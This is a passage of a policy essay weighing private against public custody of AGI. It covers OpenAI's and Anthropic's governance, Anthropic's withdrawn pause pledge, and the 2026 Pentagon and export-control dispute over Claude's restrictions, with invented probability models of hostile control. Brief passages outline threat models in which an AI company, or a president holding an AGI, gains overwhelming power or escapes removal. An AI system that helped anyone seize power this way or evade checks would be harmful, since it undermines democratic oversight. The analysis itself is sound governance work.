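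In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. While that plan was under discussion, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled. The board refused in February 2025. OpenAI's directors owed their duties to a charitable mission, whereas Twitter's had owed theirs to shareholders, who stood to gain from a high price.

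The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to change its restructuring plan, and the final version took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. At closing, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of it, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time, so its power doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

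The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions. On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model's risk is within the company's own thresholds. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in governance, though notice alone doesn't let her stop them.

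According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, the charitable mission outranked profit in every decision until 2025, and the nonprofit controlled the management of the business. The campaign says the mission's priority and the nonprofit's control now apply only to safety and security. OpenAI therefore gave up part of a safeguard while keeping the same chief executive, although elected officials intervened and saved more of it than the company had first proposed.

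The Foundation's independence also depends on who sits on its board. When the restructuring closed, Altman and every other Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the board of the business they were meant to supervise. Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, also serves only on the Foundation's board. Altman or a delegate still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the safety committee intervenes.

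A restructuring doesn't cancel rights that outsiders hold by contract. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verified that AGI had arrived, whichever came first. A buyer of OpenAI would presumably have to honor such rights.

### Anthropic's founders and trust

Anthropic has tried to settle in advance who will control it. Its filing of 26 October 2026 set out the terms of a public share sale, which closed on 20 November, according to Anthropic (2026). The company's seven co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters but no claim on profits. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new share issues don't dilute this share, and that the founders could give away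 98% of their other shares and still keep it.

Any four of the seven founders can direct the special share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If each founder independently had a 10% chance of turning out badly, the chance that at least four would is about 0.3%. The real figure must be higher, because the founders are close colleagues and two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are siblings. If the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share generally follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

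The founders' share elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people with no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the trust can also remove these four directors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and fill vacancies by majority vote. The trustees chose Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, without the presidential nomination and Senate consent that his earlier job required.

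A trust that chooses its own members protects the company from outsiders, including a rich buyer. But if most of the trustees became untrustworthy, they could keep choosing people like themselves. The law professor Kevin Frazier, whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The trust's majority has also been weaker in practice than on paper. In early October 2026, one of its four board seats was empty, leaving its directors with three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. An older version of the charter, examined in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, also let a large enough shareholder vote change the trust's powers. Under the new terms, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, Mowshowitz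 (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's employees have formal votes on certain matters, while OpenAI's had to threaten to resign to decide who ran their company.

Founder control ends if the number of founders in their joint company stays below three for 90 days, so at least five of the seven must die or leave first. If each had a 5% chance of dying or leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least five within 20 years would be about even. A founder's heirs could inherit money and ordinary shares, but they couldn't keep the special share in force.

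Once that share lapsed, ordinary shareholders could elect three directors while the trust still chose four. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually, though he thinks its members look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. The structure would make a Twitter-style takeover very difficult, but it offers much less assurance about who will be in charge in 2046, since nobody knows who the trustees will be then.

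Suppliers are another source of influence. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no votes on general matters. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses rent, but cautions that this doesn't show any supplier has used those rights as pressure. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, which should make it harder to pressure for now. But its long-term commitments, mostly for computing, total roughly $900 billion, so it could still come to depend on whoever will finance it.

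### A pledge that lapsed under the same owners

A company can drop a safeguard without any change of control. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that committed it to pause work on more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, under the same founders, the company withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that stopping alone could leave the least careful developers in front. Mowshowitz sees the same position in the October filing, which he reads as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

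The pledge was only company policy, which the board could change after consulting the trust. Amodei defends this flexibility, arguing that a fixed list of requirements can take up nearly all of a company's compliance work while missing the largest risks. He also concedes that legislation is much harder to change than a voluntary framework. Flexibility is useful if the early rules are wrong, but it gives the public little assurance that the company will keep its promises when competition makes them hard to keep.

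This episode weakens the case for private continuity more than the Twitter sale does. Good voting rules can keep out a buyer like Musk, but they can't stop trusted owners from changing their minds. A president can also abandon a policy halfway through a term, so the episode counts against private ownership only if people expect companies to keep promises better than governments do.

### Elections as a way to remove a bad custodian

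Public custody has a strong advantage here, because voters can remove a president at the next election, while an owner has no fixed term. Mark Zuckerberg has run Meta since 2004, and four people have been US president in that time. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* lists him among the founders who hold shares with extra votes. Such arrangements are becoming more common. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

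In South Korea, a political leader and a corporate leader fared very differently in the same scandal. Prosecutors accused Samsung's Lee Jae-yong of bribing a confidante of President Park Geun-hye. After mass protests, the legislature impeached Park in December 2016, and the Constitutional Court removed her from office three months later. Lee went to prison twice, received a pardon in 2022 and became Samsung's executive chairman that October.

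Forethought argues that corporate governance was "not designed to govern political power" and that nobody has shown it can. A company's AGI would by default obey either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. If it obeyed the governing bodies, the chief executive might still outwit the board, collude with it or, once the AGI was working, ignore it. Even if the board kept control, power would rest with the largest shareholders, who are a small part of society. Forethought adds that a company is less likely than a government to end up ruling the world, because its own government could take it over by force.

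Companies have held political power before. Amodei mentions the East India Company, which gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765. The British Parliament passed its first major law to supervise the company in 1773 but did not take over the government of India until 1858, after a large rebellion. Throughout this period, the company's shareholders could vote out its directors, but this did not help the people it ruled. They could not vote for Parliament either, so the takeover did not give them the protection that elections are supposed to provide.

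An AI company might gain such power much faster. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) warns that if AI rapidly speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could become an overwhelming advantage, leaving the police and armed forces dependent on one firm. She would require companies to sell any model they use internally to all buyers and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with outsiders checking compliance. These rules would limit what an owner could do, but they wouldn't give anyone the power to replace the owner.

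Supporters of private ownership can answer that voters can remove a bad custodian only while elections work. A president who used an AGI to stay in office would escape removal when the country most needed it. But elections would still work against leaders who were careless, corrupt or incompetent but would not or could not end democracy. Private owners can have the same faults, and the public may have to put up with them for decades.

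The reply is also partly an argument against private custody. Outsiders restrain owners mainly through courts, regulators and legislatures, which depend on working elections in the long run. If democracy failed, a company might keep its founders but lose the legal protection that kept them independent.

### One owner compared with a series of leaders

Suppose each new custodian of an AGI, whether a president or an owner, has a 10% chance of being bad. The number is invented, and it is the same for both so that any difference in risk comes from how often control changes hands. Over 20 years, control could rest with one owner, two owners in succession, or three to five presidents.

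| Custodians over 20 years | Chance of at least one bad custodian | Longest wait for a scheduled removal |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | 10% | No scheduled removal |
| Two owners, ten years each | 19% | No scheduled removal |
| Three presidents, two of whom serve eight years | 27% | 8 years |
| Five presidents, four years each | 41% | 4 years |

A single owner does best on the first measure, and frequent elections do best on the second. Both arrangements average two years in 20 under a bad custodian. A single owner carries a 10% chance of 20 bad years, while bad terms are more common with five presidents but last only four years each.

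Rotation is better when harm builds up over time, such as when a custodian slowly drives out critics or takes a growing share of the profits. A stable owner is better when a bad custodian can do irreversible damage within weeks, because each handover is another chance for a bad custodian to take control. A custodian of AGI could do both kinds of harm, which is one reason neither side can settle the argument by pointing to elections alone.

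These averages assume that every bad president leaves on time. If a bad president had a 20% chance of ending elections and staying for the rest of the period, the average under five-president rotation would rise from two bad years to about 2.7. At 50%, it would be about 3.7. The single owner's average would still be two, so if presidents and owners are equally likely to be bad, public custody loses its advantage as elections become easier to stop. But an owner with a 20% chance of being bad would average four bad years, which is worse than the presidents' average even when a bad president has a 50% chance of staying.

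Nobody has good evidence on whether owners or presidents are more likely to be bad. Voters and journalists examine presidential candidates for months, while a buyer may need only money and a willing board. But a founder may have spent years preparing for the dangers of AGI, and a politician may win for unrelated reasons. People can judge the present owners of AI companies to some extent, but a 20-year comparison also has to include future owners, whom nobody can identify yet.

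Congress could make private custody of an AGI more like public office by requiring founders' extra votes to expire after a fixed period at any company that holds one. Some companies already do this, often after seven or ten years. The rule would end a founder's guaranteed majority but would also expose the company to takeover, so it would work best alongside a trust or some other barrier to buyers.

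Congress could also require approval before anyone took control of an AI company. American bank regulators can already reject a buyer who lacks competence or integrity. A similar rule might have let officials examine a purchase like Musk's before it closed. But the president could probably appoint and dismiss the officials who applied it, so a hostile president could use the rule to block responsible buyers and approve an ally.

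## Whether a private company can resist a hostile government

A hostile president could control an AI company without buying it. Federal law gives presidents several ways to pressure a private developer, and in 2026 the Trump administration used or threatened most of them against Anthropic. A hostile successor would have the same tools, although this doesn't make Trump one. The dispute is therefore the best available evidence on g, the probability in the earlier model that a hostile government gains control of a company's system.

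### Five powers over a private developer

The Defense Production Act is the government's most direct legal means of compelling a company. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that agencies routinely use the act to have government orders filled first, even for software. The act also lets the president allocate a company's services on whatever conditions national defence seems to require. Presidents have rarely used this allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are uncertain.

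The strength of the government's case would depend on what it demanded. If it wanted the same model without the company's contractual limits, Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording arguably favours the government, though neither side has a sure argument. An order to retrain the model without its built-in refusals would be harder to defend, because it looks like a demand for a product the company doesn't make, which the act doesn't clearly cover. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused, but the FBI was relying on a weaker law. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts decide that training a model is a form of expression.

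Refusing an order under the act can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. If the order covered the model's weights, a restraining order would help little once the company had handed them over, even if it came only days later. The act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them (the extension in force in February 2026 ran until September 2026), so Congress regularly has a chance to narrow them.

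Export controls can stop a company from sharing a model but can't make it hand one over. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends technology abroad or gives foreigners in the United States access to it. It can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. In 2018, Congress exempted these decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action, so a company challenging an order has to argue that it violates the Constitution or clearly exceeds the statute.

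Two similar laws allow a supply-chain designation, which keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems. One covers the Pentagon's national-security systems, and companies can challenge a designation under it in a federal trial court. The other, from 2018, lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier and bar contractors from using it as a subcontractor on the agency's work. The agency head must normally warn the supplier first, but can delay the warning for urgent security reasons. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, can review the decision, according to that court's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

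The government has even more freedom in ordinary procurement. It can refuse to buy a product or insist on new terms, and a company has few grounds to sue unless it can prove something like retaliation for its speech.

Courts have limited the power of seizure most clearly. In April 1952, with a steel strike approaching during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. A district judge ruled against the seizure 21 days later, but an appeals court suspended that ruling. The government kept the mills until the Supreme Court decided *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. Six of the nine justices held that Truman needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither. Justice Jackson added that a president's power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress, which in 1947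 had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle strikes.

A president who seized an AI company without authority from Congress would face the same legal objection as Truman did when he seized the steel mills in 1952. But Truman could return the mills much as the government had found them. In the 55 days between that seizure and the Supreme Court's ruling against it, engineers could copy an AGI's weights and retrain the copy, and returning the original weights would not undo that.

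| Power | What it can do to an AI company | How quickly a court can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders first and perhaps override contractual limits | Sometimes within days |
| Export controls | Cut off foreign users and foreign staff | Uncertain, because ordinary review doesn't apply |
| Supply-chain designation | Exclude it from government systems | 17 days after the lawsuit in one 2026 case, but not at all so far in the other |
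| Procurement | Stop buying, or demand new terms | Rarely, unless the company can show a legal violation |
| Seizure | Take over the business, if Congress has authorized it | 55 days in 1952 |

Informal pressure may suit a president better, because it leaves no order to challenge. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel points out that the federal government controls permits for the power plants that data centres need and enforces antitrust law. It also has contracts with the companies that supply AI developers with chips and money, and could quietly make those contracts conditional on dropping a developer.

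### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law had not anticipated AI surveillance and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

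On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats contradicted each other, since the government would be claiming that Claude was too dangerous to use in the first case and that it was essential in the second.

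Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He also threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help during that period. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the armed forces.

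Several agencies stopped using Claude within hours. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and the company estimated the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had used both supply-chain laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's instruction to contractors and the designation under the older law. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. Its judges weighed a financial risk to one company against interfering with how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's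 summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Two models withdrawn and an unpublished framework

Relations seemed to improve in April, when Anthropic briefed officials on a powerful new model, Mythos, and discussed working with the White House. But on 12 June the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cody (2026) explains in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

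An administration official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to weaknesses in Fable 5 had triggered export controls on its latest models (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Egan, a former government legal adviser, called the controls unprecedented (*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). The administration lifted them after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Addington, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*, 2026). The models had been unavailable for 19 days, and the two sides settled the dispute without a court ruling.

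Cody argues that the controls were hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. If so, competition helped Anthropic get its models back. A company with the only AGI wouldn't have that help.

The June executive order's framework for testing new models was voluntary, but *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong post, predicted that participation would be mandatory in practice. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers it voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many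 Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, also calls it licensing in practice and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether companies can share those models with foreign governments.

A published licensing law would give a rejected company standards to cite in court. Under a voluntary framework, the company may have no formal refusal to appeal. The next president will inherit that framework and could change how it works without publicly amending anything. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. In 1965, the Supreme Court limited film censorship by requiring censors to decide quickly and to go promptly to court if they wanted to ban a film. Similar rules for AI would make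 it harder for a president to block a model by prolonging its review indefinitely.

### Conflicting rulings in August and September

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it, had denied it a chance to respond first, and had misused the older supply-chain law. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company couldn't access a model after delivering it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin's ruling still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude by lawful means.

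Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, holding that the company had not shown under *Youngstown* that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. *Youngstown* may therefore do little to protect a company's sales to the government from a later president, even though it protects the company's property from seizure.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers sabotage by "any person", which is broader than "adversary". The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's decision, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had stopped it from doing some tasks government users requested. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic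 for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

Lin had read the same events differently. The refusals she examined came from a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the overseas case, the record showed only that an executive had questioned how the military used Claude, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object.

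If an AI's trained rules lead it to refuse orders, the majority's reasoning in the September ruling could help a hostile president use those refusals to justify removing it from government and buying a more obedient one. A court might distinguish refusals of unlawful orders from refusals of lawful ones, but probably only after the replacement had begun.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

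### What Anthropic kept and what it lost

Anthropic kept its ownership, its weights and the two restrictions. It could still sell to the public, and Lin's ruling blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott. In the California case, the Justice Department also conceded that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Government lawyers argued that the company had suffered little, since its valuation had risen and it was still speaking freely. Lin answered that it had suffered little because her earlier order had protected it.

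Anthropic lost its place in the Pentagon's supply chain, 19 days of access to two models, and some control over when it released new ones. It also lost business that the government had no legal power to take away. One partner had already switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the September ruling, lawyers suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

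The Pentagon could obtain AI from companies other than Anthropic. Rozenshtein reported in February that other leading companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. Anthropic kept control of its own technology, but that may have done little to limit what the government could do with AI.

For models the Pentagon already had, the restrictions were also weaker than they sounded. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't change or switch off a delivered model. The ban on mass surveillance was only a promise in a contract. A hostile president who inherited a working copy could break that promise in secret, and Anthropic would have to find out before it could refuse to supply later versions.

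### Thompson, Luckey, Patel and Wiblin

The dispute set off an argument about whether a company should be able to resist the government at all. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, starts from Amodei's own comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. He argues that if AI is that powerful, its developer is building a power that could rival the US military, and no government will tolerate that. In his view, Anthropic therefore had to accept a subordinate position or expect the state to try to destroy it.

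Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, replies that this may predict what governments do but doesn't justify it. He argues that a government that truly feared private superweapons would regulate the whole industry and probably ask Congress for new powers. Instead, the Trump administration punished one company over a contract, and accepted from OpenAI the same termination conditions it had called intolerable from Anthropic.

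Thompson's prediction was only partly right in 2026, because the government attacked Anthropic but the company survived. But the prediction becomes more convincing as AI improves. A government can tolerate a defiant supplier if it can buy something similar elsewhere. It would be under much more pressure to take over a company with an AGI that nobody else could match, so private ownership may be least secure for the most dangerous systems.

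Patel thinks supply-chain designations could weaken as AI spreads into every product, because contractors may find it impossible to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work. Military contracts are a tiny share of revenue for many contractors, and they might give those up rather than their AI supplier. Weaker designations still wouldn't stop a president from using force.

Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the armed forces. Even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, and Luckey doesn't want a supplier making those decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the related complaint that the August decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves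 control over lawful uses of its technology.

Wiblin accepts that this could be a good reason to change suppliers. But he argues that people in a democracy must be free to refuse work they object to, and notes that Anthropic's contract didn't let it suddenly cut off the military. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of AI as unrestricted use. The poll is weak support, because an opinion survey can't authorize a company to make military policy. A better reply to Luckey is that elected leaders deserve this deference because voters can remove them, and a hostile president would use the AI to stop voters from doing so.

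Patel thinks neither the government nor the AI companies should be trusted to control superintelligence alone. He says that if he had been defence secretary, he would probably have refused Anthropic's terms. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to withdraw Starlink, his satellite network, from any war he decided Congress hadn't authorized. No military could rely on such a supplier. But Patel thinks the government should then have bought from another company, and he sees no reason to think the Pentagon would be a better steward than the companies. He compares AI with industrialization, which also produced terrible weapons. Free societies banned particular weapons and uses without giving the state control of every factory.

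The best reply to Patel is that someone has to control these systems in the meantime, so even if nobody is fit to do it, people still have to choose the least bad custodian. The comparison with industrialization also has a weakness, because factories depended on workers who could strike, and an AGI might not depend on such workers.

Wiblin comes closest to addressing succession risk when he suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary who would never abuse AI might still welcome contractual limits on it, because they could restrain a less scrupulous successor. But the limits in Anthropic's contract didn't survive one administration. The Pentagon signed the $200 million agreement in July 2025 and was demanding an end to all restrictions within months, under the same secretary. When other suppliers are willing to take the work, a government can abandon a contract about as easily as an executive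 order. Still, Hegseth needed Anthropic's consent to remove the restrictions, and asking for it started a public fight. Rozenshtein would prefer Congress to set rules for military AI that could bind every supplier at once.

### How much delay a company adds

The case that private ownership can delay a hostile government is stronger than the case that it can stop one permanently. Anthropic won its first court order 27 days after Trump told agencies to stop using it. In the other case, it waited 200 days for a decision and lost. A president who began pressuring a company on inauguration day could wait out either delay and still have more than three years left. But either delay could be too long for a president who needed a new system a few weeks before an election.

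Those figures come from a dispute in which the administration obeyed the court. Lin noted that the government had complied with her first order for more than five months. A president willing to defy judges could send armed agents to the data centre, and the outcome would then depend on the company's engineers and on whether the agents were willing to carry out the order.

A private company's involvement also makes secrecy harder. People were publicly debating Hegseth's ultimatum before its three-day deadline passed, whereas an order to retrain a government-owned AGI might never leave a classified project. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The publicity didn't win the September case, but it alerted Congress and other companies to what the government was asking for.

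The president can't dismiss a company's engineers or appoint their replacements. If enough engineers threatened to leave while the company still needed their work, they could stop executives from giving in to the president. But the June export order cut the company's foreign employees off from two of its models, and a president could use the same power to disable a team that was resisting.

Competitors can help a company under pressure, and OpenAI and Microsoft both supported Anthropic's challenge. But they can also supply whatever it refuses to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company refuses an unlawful demand 80% of the time, and that courts then protect it in time in 60% of cases. A hostile president would get the company's system with probability

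1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 52%.

That is close to the 50% failure rate assumed earlier for public safeguards, so private ownership would add no protection. If a rival were also 70% likely to sell the president something just as useful, the president would get what they wanted about 86% of the time. If the company were 90% likely to refuse, courts were 90% likely to protect it in time, and there were no suitable rival, the figure would fall to 19%. A company's resistance can therefore help, but mainly when its system is hard to replace and courts act before the government has a copy.

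### A takeover in haste

Keeping AGI in private hands also carries the risk that a government will take it over in a crisis, without safeguards in place. A planned public project could begin with an oversight board, divided keys and a specification that Congress had debated. In an emergency takeover, the president might order the company's engineers to take instructions from the White House, and the next president would inherit that arrangement if it lasted.

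The June export order is a small example of such improvisation. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats it as evidence that developers and officials need a more stable regulatory system, and the Brennan Center (2026) called it chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI. The order only restricted access, and the government could reverse it in less than three weeks. A rushed decision about who could change an AGI's weights might be much harder to undo.

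The United States government has taken over an industry before Congress set detailed rules for the takeover. Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917, using a wartime power that Congress had granted the year before. Congress did not pass a law setting compensation and a time limit until March 1918, and the owners got the railways back in March 1920. The twelve weeks without detailed rules did little lasting harm to the railways, but a similar gap would give a hostile president time to copy and retrain an AGI.

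Congress could prepare by passing a standby law that said who would hold the weights, who would have to approve retraining, and when government control would end. But such a law might give a hostile president the authority Truman lacked in 1952, when he lost in the Supreme Court because no statute authorized his seizure of the steel mills. A safer version would ban any takeover unless both houses of Congress approved it at the time, and would apply the safeguards from the start of any takeover. A president who ignored the ban would be acting against the stated will of Congress, which is where Justice Jackson considered presidential power weakest. The law could also require the government to return the system and destroy its copies if approval lapsed, although nobody could be certain that every copy was gone.
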